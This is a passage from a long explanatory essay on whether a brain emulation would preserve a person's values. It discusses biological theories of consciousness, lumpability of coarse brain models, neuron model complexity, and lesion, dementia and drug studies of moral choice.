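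The third difference is that a limited energy supply shapes what the brain computes, as well as how fast. Some neurons, for example, fire faster by adjusting their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, so each spike uses less energy. Milinkovic and Aru think that keeping scales separate would take too much energy, so evolution reused the same processes at several scales. Seth reports a related argument about "mortal computation". Software that can move between machines needs hardware that constantly corrects errors, which takes a lot of energy. Brains use very little, so whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it. But this argument is about how brains work with limited energy, and a data center with far more energy might still model the result.

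Milinkovic and his colleagues also measured how strongly a coarse summary of brain activity depends on the finer activity beneath it. The dependence was generally higher in waking people than in people in deep sleep or under the anesthetics propofol and xenon, but ketamine sometimes preserved or even increased it. These results suggest that a coarse summary of a waking brain loses something. But both the coarse and fine descriptions are of brain activity, so the results are little evidence about whether a model needs to include the molecules.

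The theory is mainly about consciousness. *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, an article its proponents wrote about the paper for Neuroscience News, conditionally extends the claim to "mind-like cognition". The proponents don't require a carbon-based system, and would accept a new kind of machine that computed in the right way. Milinkovic describes their conditions as necessary at best, and not sufficient for consciousness.

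### Biological naturalism

Seth puts more weight on life itself. Biological naturalism, in his sense, is the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument for this view starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception which holds that experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them mainly to regulate the body, for example by keeping blood pressure or temperature within bounds. Seth thinks emotions are experiences based on these predictions about the body, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

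He then argues that this regulation has no natural lower limit, since each cell also keeps itself in existence by continually rebuilding its own parts. Seth draws on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which a living thing's survival and a brain's reduction of its prediction errors can both be described as minimizing a quantity called free energy. If they are the same process, experience and metabolism may be hard to separate. Seth acknowledges that scientists still dispute what this equivalence means, and that his argument may be wrong.

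A computer model of all this might not be enough for experience, because simulating something doesn't usually produce it. As Seth puts it, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." Thinking may be different, and he accepts that a good enough simulation of some forms of intelligence could count as the real thing, since intelligence is about what a system does. He suggests more tentatively that other forms may never be simulated adequately.

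Mandelbaum also presents Block's argument that experience depends on biology. In a classic experiment, people briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue then told them which row to report, they could report three or four letters from any row. Without a cue, they could report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they had experienced all twelve, so experience must be more than having information available for reasoning and speech. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility, not that this argument establishes it. Even if Block is right, the extra experience is of letters that people can't report or reason about, so it is unlikely to affect whether the researcher signs.

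*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026) argues that experience doesn't need our particular biology. It reasons that the universe probably contains at least a thousand species with sophisticated behavior, made of substantially different things, and that some of those made differently from us are conscious, because it would be odd if we were the exception. But Seth could accept this, because those species would presumably be alive. The argument counts more against requiring carbon or human neurons than against requiring life.

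| Who | What a digital copy might lack | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelbaum | Neuromodulators and hormones; perhaps the biology that feeling requires | Both consciousness and cognition |
| Cao | The brain's functional organization | Cognition |
| Godfrey-Smith | Metabolism, and the behavior that depends on it | Both |
| Milinkovic and Aru | A mixed, many-scaled, energy-limited kind of computation | Consciousness, and possibly cognition |
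| Seth | Life | Consciousness; more tentatively, some forms of intelligence |

### Does caring require feeling?

Suppose Seth is right and the emulated researcher feels nothing. She might still have the original's values. Ranking outcomes doesn't seem to require experience, since a chess program ranks moves. Being motivated by the ranking is less clear, and Mandelbaum's argument is about this part:

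1. Feeling may depend on biology that a copy lacks.
2. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way.
3. So the copy may want nothing.
4. On many theories, part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to cause action.
5. So the copy may have no beliefs either, and would do nothing on its own.

Hanson answers that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behavior as the original brain. He says employers never find out whether their employees' motivations are real or fake, and don't need to. A commenter on his post objected that Mandelbaum was discussing a copy of the connectome alone, which would behave differently. That seems to be the right reading of much of the paper. On that reading, though, the missing chemistry explains the difference in behavior, and the claim about feeling adds nothing to the explanation.

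If a copy has the original's functional organization, the last step of Mandelbaum's argument fails. Each of the copy's states still causes the next, so it would still refuse to sign even if it felt nothing and we called none of those states a desire.

Seth's account suggests a different reason for doubt, although he doesn't apply it to a copy's values. Living things have a stake in what happens to them, and Seth notes that their goals typically come from within, while a designer gives a machine its goals. But it doesn't seem to follow that nothing can really matter to a system that doesn't have to stay alive. The researcher's concern for strangers may have grown out of a nervous system that evolved to regulate a body, but regulating her body is not her reason for refusing to sign. An emulation's ranking would also come from her, not from goals that its makers wrote.

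The body could matter in a more ordinary way. Perhaps the researcher's stomach tightens when she reads a suspicious log, and over the years she has learned to reread the log when that happens. A copy that never got this signal would lack part of her judgment, even if its values were intact. Mandelbaum thinks giving a copy a substitute body and surroundings would be fairly easy compared with copying the brain. It may be harder than he thinks, since an unrealistic body is one of Muñoz Arias's possible explanations for why his model flies fell over.

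A copy without bodily needs is also in a different situation from her, because it has no rent to pay and doesn't get tired at the end of a long review. When it refuses to sign, it gives up less than she would, so its refusal is weaker evidence of what it would do if it had more to lose.

### Adding variables instead of chemicals

The main reply to arguments like Cao's is that a model can represent chemistry without containing any. An emulation already represents the voltage across a membrane as a number, and it could represent the concentration of dopamine the same way. Linssen and Koene see no fundamental reason why a simulation couldn't include enough biophysical detail to behave indistinguishably from a particular person's brain.

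For example, describing the four-state counter only as odd or even failed once it had a button. Adding one variable, for which half of the cycle the counter is in, fixes the description completely without including the gears.

A neuromodulator could enter the fly model in much the same way, by scaling how much each spike raises the receiving neuron's input, g. A simple extension would be

increase in g = 0.275n(1 + c)

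τ꜀ dc/dt = r − c

where n is the number of excitatory synapses the spike arrives through, c is the local effect of the modulator, r depends on how much of it other neurons are releasing, and τ꜀ sets how slowly the effect builds up and fades. When c is 1, a single spike needs only about 80 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, instead of the usual 160. A connection with 100 synapses would therefore fail to trigger the neuron at one time and succeed at another, with no change in the wiring. Real modulators do more complicated things than this, but they could still be extra variables.

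The worm results fit this reply well. Randi's atlas contains no neuropeptides, only numbers for how one neuron's activity affects another's, yet it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. The experiment counts against copying only the wiring, but it also shows that measurements can supply some of what the wiring leaves out. However, those numbers might not hold when a worm is starving, and a model meant to cover that case would need to represent what changes.

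None of this answers Seth's claim about consciousness, because a variable that stands for dopamine isn't dopamine. Simulating an experience may not produce one, just as simulating a storm doesn't wet the streets. But a simulated decision can have the same effect as a real one, as when a simulated reviewer's refusal holds up a real release.

This reply makes emulation more demanding. Mandelbaum points out that the lower the level of the relevant details, the more an emulation's makers have to know and record. Every new variable needs a rule for how it changes and a starting value measured in the person being emulated. If the model had to follow individual molecules, emulation would probably be infeasible. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computing.

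Concentrations take much less storage. A human brain is about 1.2 liters, or about a trillion cubes 10 micrometers on a side. Storing a nitric oxide level for each cube would take about a trillion numbers, far fewer than the hundred trillion or more synapses the emulation has to represent anyway. Cubes 1 micrometer on a side would require a thousand times as many numbers. Nobody knows how small the cubes must be to preserve the researcher's decisions.

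## Whether fine detail averages out

Storing one nitric oxide level for each cube of brain tissue works only if the molecules' positions within the cube don't matter. Every proposal for copying a brain leaves something out on similar grounds, and supporters often say that the missing details average out. For systems that move randomly between states, an exact test can show whether a coarse description can omit the details.

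### When a coarse description is exact

A Markov chain is a system whose present state fixes the probability of each possible next state, so its earlier history adds nothing. To describe it coarsely, one sorts its states into groups and records only the current group. The coarse description is self-contained if every fine state in a group has the same probability of moving to each other group. Mathematicians call this strong lumpability. For any two states i and j in the same group, and any other group B, it requires

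Σ p(k|i) = Σ p(k|j)

where p(k|i) is the probability of moving from i to k, and both sums run over the states k in B. The two states may still favor different states within B.

The four-state counter, described as odd or even, passes this test without its button but fails with it. A system that takes inputs therefore has to pass for every input it might receive.

Suppose the safety researcher's managers repeatedly ask her to sign, and a coarse model of her has two states, "refuses" and "complies". A finer model splits "refuses" into two states, a1 and a2, which might differ in the level of a stress hormone that the coarse model leaves out. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If her chance of complying at the next request is 0.10 in both a1 and a2, the coarse model is exact with that single number, however often she switches between a1 and a2.

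If the chance is 0.10 in a1 but 0.30 in a2, no single number is always right. Her chance of complying is then

0.10w + 0.30(1 − w)

where w is the probability that she is in a1, given that she is refusing. If w is usually 90 percent, the chance is 0.12. If stress reverses the mix, so that w is 10 percent, the chance is 0.28. A model fitted to ordinary weeks would predict 0.12 on the stressful day as well. Assuming the mix stays the same from one request to the next, the model gives her a 53 percent chance of still refusing after five requests, when the true figure is 19 percent.

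Leaving out the fine states can also make her past responses seem to affect her when they don't. Suppose she is equally likely to start in a1 or a2 and never switches. Her chance of complying is 0.20 at the first request. If she refuses ten times, she is probably in a1, and her chance of complying at the next request is about 0.115. Someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that refusing was making her more stubborn, although her state had not changed.

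### Levels that work like software

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses lumpability to define when a natural system has a level that works like software. A program that adds two numbers gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. A level of a brain would work like software if events at that level depended only on other events at the same level.

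A level's behavior can be forecast from its own history or from the full fine-grained history. If the fine-grained history never improves the forecast, the level has informational closure. This is provably equivalent to causal closure, which means that every fine difference that affects the level's future is already visible at that level. A system's possible histories can also be grouped into "causal states", each containing the histories that give the same forecast. Under some technical conditions, a level is causally closed exactly when it corresponds to a strongly lumpable grouping of these causal states.

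Computational closure is a weaker property than strong lumpability. It requires that states of the simplest machine that generates the fine behavior can be merged to give the simplest machine that generates the coarse behavior. Weak lumpability is enough to guarantee this, and it requires only that the coarse description behave as a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution over fine states.

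One of their examples shows how much a description with only the weaker property can leave out. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. States 1 and 3 always lead to group A, states 2 and 4 always lead to group B, and the system is equally likely to land on either state in the group. If all four states start out equally likely, the sequence of groups looks like a series of fair coin flips. The coarse description is computationally closed, because a very simple machine can generate coin flips. Yet anyone who knew the current fine state could predict the next group every time. If stress made state 2 more common than state 1, the flips would no longer be fair. The researcher's colleagues want to rely on her copy on unusual days too, so the copy needs the stronger property.

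### Where averaging works

Rosas and colleagues also describe systems that pass the strong test. One is a simple model of a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, the probability that it loses one is qz/n, whichever molecules they are. Knowing which molecule is where therefore doesn't help predict the number in each chamber.

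This works because any molecule can replace any other. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) connects self-contained levels with symmetries of this general kind. Neurons are much less interchangeable. In Muñoz Arias's simulated fly, swapping a neuron's partners for others of the same type preserved the response to sugar but usually changed the leg reflex. Learning presumably makes neurons even less interchangeable, because it changes particular synapses. A copy of a person has to preserve what that person has learned.

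A more relevant example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and the synapses store several patterns of activity. The strength of the connection between neurons i and j is

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σ pᵢpⱼ

where n is the number of neurons, pᵢ is the value of neuron i in a stored pattern, and the sum runs over the patterns. The coarse description ignores individual neurons and records only how well the current activity matches each pattern, from −1 for its exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

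For example, four neurons might store the patterns ++++ and ++−−. In the state −+++ the first neuron is off, and in +−++ the second is. Both states match the first pattern to degree 0.5 and the second to degree −0.5. Each neuron then receives the same input in either state, so the probabilities for the next step are the same. In a network with a thousand neurons and five patterns, the five degrees of match would predict later matches as well as the states of all thousand neurons would.

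Each of those five numbers is a weighted average of the neurons' activity, with the weights set by a stored pattern, so nobody could write down the coarse description without knowing what the network had learned. A person's values might have a similarly compact description, but anyone making a copy of her would have to find it, perhaps by measuring her synapses first. The network's synapses also follow the formula exactly and never change, unlike those in a brain.

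Most ways of grouping a system's states fail the test. Rosas and colleagues call lumpability "the exception and not the rule", and in the researcher example, it would fail if her chance of giving in to each request were 0.11 in a2 instead of 0.10. But a failure that small makes little difference. If she stayed in one fine state throughout, her chance of still refusing after five requests would be 59 percent in a1 and 56 percent in a2.

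*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) uses two "defects" to measure how far a coarse description falls short. One concerns whether a model confined to the coarse level can reproduce the coarse dynamics, and the other whether a coarse state can stand in for the fine states it summarizes. Both must be small for the description to be usable, and for a brain they would have to stay small under stress and after learning, as well as in ordinary conditions.

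### Chaos and noise

If the researcher's brain is chaotic, a small initial difference d₀ between it and the copy grows roughly as

d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

until it is as large as the system's normal variation. If differences doubled every tenth of a second, for instance, they would grow about a thousandfold each second. Measuring her brain a thousand times more precisely would then keep the copy on track for only one more second.

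Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that a copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, because the original brain would not follow the same path twice either. Similarly, a casino can replace a worn die with any die that has the same odds, even if the new one lands differently on a given throw.

An error smaller than the noise can still matter if it always pushes in the same direction. For example, a little extra weight on one side of a die affects a single throw much less than the motion of the thrower's hand does, but it changes the results over thousands of throws.

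Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and the copy gets each of their strengths wrong by about 10 percent. If the errors are independent, they mostly average out and the total is off by only about 0.1 percent, because their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. But if all the strengths are 10 percent too high, the total is also 10 percent too high. The overestimate of one class of connections in Minnick and colleagues' fly model was an error of this kind.

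Apparent noise may be a detail the model has left out. In the four-state example, the groups seemed to behave randomly only because the observer couldn't see the fine states. If the researcher sometimes gives in for no apparent reason, the cause might be random molecular events or a hormone that rises before every deadline. A model can replace the molecular events with random numbers drawn with the right probabilities, but it has to include the hormone.

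A single decision isn't enough to tell which kind of error a copy has. If her chance of complying under stress is 0.28 and the copy's is 0.12, either of them might refuse on a given day. Over fifty comparable requests, she would comply about 14 times and the copy about 6 times, which is usually a clear enough difference. But she is unlikely to face fifty comparable requests to approve an unsafe release.

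### One neuron can change a decision

Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht (2008) to show that tiny disturbances can affect behavior. Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers. They then made a single neuron in that area fire a short burst of about 14 pulses. The rats responded significantly more often than on trials without stimulation, and on average the burst produced a response in about 5 percent of trials. Stimulating neurons that seemed to be excitatory made the rats slightly more likely to respond, while stimulating inhibitory ones had stronger and more variable effects.

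Two brain states that differed only in one neuron's burst led to a response with probabilities about 5 percentage points apart. In terms of the lumpability test, a model that merges the two states would miss that difference. The effect would be large for one neuron if the rat's brain weighted the region's many neurons equally. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve detection. They suggest that the brain gives disproportionate weight to interneurons, which mostly act on nearby cells, and to deep-layer neurons that respond strongly to touch.

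The experiment doesn't imply that a copy has to reproduce every burst. The rats had learned in training to notice stimulation in this part of the brain, and the burst usually had no effect. If the researcher is almost evenly torn, a burst in one neuron might decide whether she signs, but that is part of the randomness in her own decisions. The copy has to be torn over the same cases and give in about as often. To do that, it may need to capture which neurons influence the decision most, and a model that averages over whole groups of neurons loses this information.

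### How simple a model neuron can be

If a copy has to represent individual neurons, it also matters how much detail each one needs. The fly models described earlier treat a neuron as adding up its inputs and firing when their sum reaches a threshold. But a real neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs, can respond in strongly nonlinear ways. For example, two inputs that arrive together on the same stretch of a branch can have more effect than the sum of their separate effects.

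Some neuroscientists test how far they can simplify the description of a neuron by training an artificial network to reproduce the output of a detailed neuron model. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* describes an early result from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who published the work in 2021. When they added the currents from NMDA receptors to the detailed model, the artificial network needed seven layers to reproduce its output. These receptors have relatively long-lasting effects, which make the relation between the neuron's inputs and its output more complex.

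A seven-layer network is far more complex than a simple threshold device, but a computer could run it. Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, doesn't think results like this settle how much computation a neuron requires. He says adding other features of neurons could require many more layers. Ten might be manageable, but 500 would be very difficult, and nobody knows how many are needed.

He also warns that the inputs used in a test can make a neuron look simpler than it is. Nonlinear effects in dendrites are often stronger when inputs arrive close together in time and place, and there is evidence that inputs cluster this way in living brains. Random inputs cluster less, so a simplified model may do well on them and badly on realistic ones. One competition for neuron models assumed both that inputs arrive at random and that dendrites simply add them up. The organizers calculated the resulting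 current, injected it into the cell body and recorded the spikes, which bypassed the dendrites, the hardest part of the neuron to model.

A model can match a detailed neuron model without matching a real neuron, because detailed models are simplified too. Most of them greatly simplify how calcium moves around inside a neuron and affects some of its ion channels, which Druckmann calls their worst simplification. A neuron may have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of channel, spread unevenly over its surface, and researchers can't work out where they are from spikes alone.

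Some neuroscientists prefer to leave out each kind of complexity until a model proves to need it. Others reply that neuroscientists couldn't currently tell if the complexity mattered. Druckmann tends toward the second view, though he considers the first fair and practical. He says no results definitively show that the details average out across populations of neurons. He thinks the field gave up on detailed models largely because it lacked the data to constrain them.

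He would nonetheless be extremely surprised if a future working model of human intelligence contained much biophysical detail. He expects engineers to find more efficient ways to get the same nonlinear effects, so that the model looks more like a huge network of simple artificial neurons. His prediction is about matching what human brains can do in general. A copy of the researcher could use the same substitutes, but its makers would still have to adjust them to match her.

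### The transistor comparison

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argues that a neuron's complexity is a poor guide to how complex a model of it must be. He compares neurons with transistors. A model that captures everything measurable about a transistor needs dozens of obscure parameters, but a model meant only to reproduce a chip's calculations can treat each transistor as a switch. The switch model is completely wrong about how a transistor responds to heat, for example, but it still gives the correct calculations.

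Byrnes suggests that a neuron's contribution to thought may be a tiny fraction of everything it does. If so, it makes no sense to call a neuron model 90 percent accurate without saying what it has to be accurate about. He thinks that studying a neuron in isolation can't reveal which fraction matters, just as studying one transistor can't reveal what a chip computes. He would first work out the brain's general algorithm, then scan an individual's brain for the stored quantities that hold that person's memories and desires.

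One reply is that engineers designed chips so that a switch model would be enough. Logic circuits restore each signal to a clear high or low voltage, which removes small deviations before they can build up and, in effect, makes the chip lumpable. Milinkovic and Aru point out that nobody designed neurons this way.

Evolution may have made the brain's large-scale behavior insensitive to some fine details, because a brain has to keep working when neurons die and synapses fail to transmit. Rosas and colleagues also point out that an organism can control large-scale quantities much more easily than individual molecules, so it benefits from being able to control those quantities without tracking the details below them. But natural selection would have favored this reliability only in conditions that affected survival, and only as far as survival required. For example, it could have kept the researcher's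 breathing steady while leaving her resistance to a manager dependent on her hormones.

Byrnes's comparison is a good answer to the argument that a copy must be complex because neurons are complex. It gives much less reason to think that any particular simple model of a neuron is enough, and Byrnes acknowledges that the neuron's role may not be simple.

### Experiments that would help decide

Experimenters could apply the lumpability test to a small circuit. They would bring it repeatedly to the same coarse state, such as the same spikes and synaptic strengths, while varying something the coarse model omits, such as the level of a neuromodulator. If this changed the probabilities of the circuit's next coarse states, the model would need another variable. By the usual statistical standards, telling a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.30 takes about 60 trials in each condition. Small failures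 will be hard to find, because telling 0.10 from 0.12 takes about 3,800.

The experimenters should also change the usual mix of fine states by making an animal hungry, tired or stressed, and repeat the test after it has learned something. A model that passes only when the animal is rested may be weakly lumpable. Rosas and colleagues say that applying their theory to data from large systems is not straightforward, mainly because the causal states are hard to estimate. A worm or a small piece of tissue is therefore a better place to start than a human brain.

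To test simplified models of a single neuron, researchers need to know which inputs reach its dendrites in a living animal. They could then compare the models' responses to those inputs with the real neuron's. This is currently very difficult. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, experimenters can't stimulate all of a neuron's input cells in different combinations, and recording directly from one dendrite and the cell body at the same time takes world-class skill.

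Many animal experiments require only one of two responses to one of two stimuli. Druckmann points out that a few very simple model neurons can do this, as can models that look nothing like neurons, so success on these tasks is little evidence of how much detail richer behavior requires. A better experiment would start with a detailed model that predicts how one animal behaves in a varied environment. Researchers would remove one kind of detail at a time, refit the simpler model to data from ordinary conditions, and test whether it still predicted that animal's behavior under new ones.

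Druckmann doubts that neuroscientists have much incentive to settle the question. Most of them don't expect to see a working copy of a human brain during their careers, and their current research doesn't depend on the answer.

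## Which parts and processes of the brain carry values

Injuries, dementia and medicines change particular parts or chemicals in living brains, and some of them change what people care about. Neuroscientists have studied these changes in whole regions, single neurons and brain chemistry. Nobody can yet test the question more directly by removing one kind of detail at a time from a working model of a person.

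### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six people with vmPFC damage on both sides, acquired as adults, with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the action proposed in each. In 21 of them the action was "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people.

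The three groups gave similar answers when a scenario had nothing to do with morality, or when the harm was less direct, as in turning the boxcar toward one person. They also almost always agreed in eight personal scenarios where the answer was easy; nobody with vmPFC damage, for example, would abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. In the other 13 personal scenarios, people with vmPFC damage were much more willing to do harm to benefit more people. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other damage. If healthy people said yes 30 percent of the time, for instance, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that people with vmPFC damage said yes about 67 percent of the time.

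These patients could still reason. Their IQ scores ranged from 84 to 143, and people with such damage generally keep their knowledge of social and moral rules. But five of the six had severe losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without an emotional reaction to the harm, the patients relied on explicit rules, such as not hurting people and saving as many as possible. These rules agree in the easy scenarios but conflict in the hard ones, where the patients had less emotional resistance to choosing the option that saved the most people.

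A safety reviewer with this damage might still give every reason for repeating the two missing runs, but the thought of an injured stranger might count for less if the product was also expected to help thousands of people.

People with vmPFC damage also reject unfair offers of money more often than others do, even when refusing leaves both sides with nothing. A utilitarian would take the money, so the damage did not simply turn the patients into utilitarians. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger.

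The study included only six patients, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance, but other lesion studies have had similar results. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with vmPFC damage choose the utilitarian option more often in extreme personal dilemmas, decide faster, and have weaker skin responses while deciding. They also tend to judge an act by its result and overlook the person's intention.

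All of those dilemmas are hypothetical. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) tested real effort in a larger sample: 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle hard for a larger one. The reward went to the participant half the time and to an anonymous stranger otherwise.

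The vmPFC patients worked for themselves about as readily as anyone else. When the stranger would benefit, their odds of choosing to work were about a third of the healthy group's and a quarter of the other patients'. They earned the stranger about 25 percent less. The differences in choices had p-values of around 0.03, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, this is evidence about how much effort people will make for someone else, which is closer to what the researcher's colleagues want to know.

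Lockwood and colleagues also had enough patients to compare parts of the region. Damage to its inner surface was associated with less help for the stranger, while damage farther to the side was associated with relatively more. A model of the brain as a set of whole regions (level 2 in Sandberg and Bostrom's list) would merge these two areas, which seem to have opposite effects on how much someone does for others.

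Damage outside the vmPFC can also change moral choices. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with damage to both hippocampi approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did. Damage to the vmPFC has the opposite effect. The hippocampus is best known for its role in memory, and patients with hippocampal damage may approve less often because they can't easily picture the people they would save. So a change in someone's choices after a lesion doesn't show that the damaged tissue stored their values.

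Brain scans of healthy people haven't resolved which parts and processes of the brain carry values. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non-Dilemma Contexts* pools many imaging studies and finds activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) during moral tasks without a dilemma, and in other regions during dilemmas. Earlier pooled analyses found different patterns.

### Dementia that changes character

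In the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia, the frontal and temporal lobes degenerate, and a person's conduct and personality often change early. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed a family member of each of 248 patients, of whom 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The relatives rated how the patient's traits had changed and whether the patient still seemed like the same person.

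Average ratings of how much the patient was the same person underneath, on a five-point scale, were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Across all four questions about identity, frontotemporal dementia differed from ALS by about one and a half standard deviations and from Alzheimer's by a little under half of one. Change in moral traits was by far the best predictor of whether a patient seemed like someone else, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the analysis accounted for the other symptoms.

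The respondents were volunteers from online support groups, and the same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity. Someone who feels that her husband has become a stranger may describe all his traits more harshly. The study measures how a patient seems to others, not where values are in the brain. Still, if relatives react to moral change more than to forgetting, a copy that remembers everything but cares about different things will probably seem to them like the wrong person.

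Values can also persist while memory declines. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia. They conclude that people with Alzheimer's typically remain averse to harming others even as their memory and reasoning decline, while behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia makes patients more willing to accept harm for a greater good.

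The evidence is less uniform than that summary suggests. The review gives no pooled effect size because the studies used such different tests. In one of the studies, 26 patients with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia made normal moral choices, but 61.5 percent of them felt "extremely good" about their decisions in the hardest cases. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, interviewed seven patients and seven healthy people. The two groups had almost the same average score for utilitarian choices. The patients mostly explained their choices in terms of kindness and altruism, and they gave 10 of the 12 reports of joy.

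The study had seven people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference in choices. It is still a reason not to assume that someone who gives a utilitarian answer is cold. Perhaps some patients still rank other people's welfare highly but no longer feel concern for the one person they would have to harm.

Lesions and dementia destroy neurons along with all the synapses and molecules in them, so their effects would look the same whether values depended on firing patterns or on the chemistry inside each cell. We therefore can't learn from them how detailed a copy of a brain has to be to preserve a person's values.

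### Neurons that track what a choice is worth

Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence of how the brain ranks options. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey's choices show how much it values one juice relative to the other. For instance, if it takes one drop of grape as readily as three drops of apple, it values grape three times as much per drop.

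While the monkeys chose, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and overlaps with what many studies call the vmPFC. Some neurons fired more as the value of one particular juice on offer rose. Others fired according to the value of whichever offer the monkey chose, so they would fire about equally for one drop of grape and three of apple if the monkey valued them equally. The firing of a third group depended on which juice the monkey chose. No group's firing depended on which side of the screen an offer was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

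Padoa-Schioppa later found that these neurons adapt to the range of values available. When the largest offer goes up, each extra drop adds less to the firing rate. The same rate can therefore stand for different values on different occasions, so a copy's makers couldn't read a preference from the firing alone. They would also need to know what range the neuron had adapted to and how other neurons use its signal.

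This evidence was only correlational until 2020, when Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues stimulated the area electrically. When the monkeys saw both juices at once, a weak current raised the value of both, but more so for the juice whose amounts varied over the wider range. This shifted choices toward that juice, as the researchers had predicted. A strong current made the monkeys' choices more erratic.

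These results fit a fairly coarse description, in which a preference depends on how fast groups of neurons fire. They can't rule out a need for more detail, since electrodes that record spikes don't measure hormone levels. It is also unclear how much of choice happens here. Laurence Hunt and Benjamin Hayden argued in 2017 that many regions contribute to a choice together, rather than one region computing values and another comparing them. A monkey's preference for grape juice is also very simple compared with human judgments that involve imagining a stranger, doubting a risk estimate or resisting a manager.

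### Serotonin, dopamine and the price of a shock

Medicines can change choices within hours. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), by the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues, reports an experiment with citalopram, an antidepressant that makes serotonin act for longer at synapses. According to NEJM Clinician, 24 healthy volunteers took part in the double-blind crossover experiment, which compared a placebo, citalopram and a drug that acts on norepinephrine. On citalopram, people more often judged it forbidden to cause an emotionally vivid harm, such as pushing someone to their death, even to save others. The effect was stronger in people with more empathy.

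*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* offers one possible explanation, that serotonin makes people hold back from acting when they expect a bad outcome. If so, a drug that raises serotonin might make someone less likely to push a man off a bridge without making her care more about him.

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues designed the next experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), to separate these possibilities. They gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo. Using real money and real electric shocks, each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks would go to either the volunteer or an anonymous stranger. In half the setups, pressing a key added shocks, and in the others it removed them. If the drug only made people hold back, it should have affected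 their choices only when pressing the key added shocks.

The volunteers on citalopram wanted considerably more money to accept each shock. Holding back didn't explain this effect, and neither did feeling the shocks more strongly, since the drug left pain thresholds unchanged.

| Who receives the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35 pence | 60 pence | 1.71 |
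| A stranger | 44 pence | 73 pence | 1.66 |

The groups differed by about half a standard deviation in how heavily they weighed harm. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did.

Another 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. Most people on the placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Levodopa narrowed this gap, and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks. This result is weaker, with a p-value of 0.04, and the full comparison didn't establish that the two drugs affect the gap differently. Crockett led both the 2010 and 2015 studies, so confirmation from an independent laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

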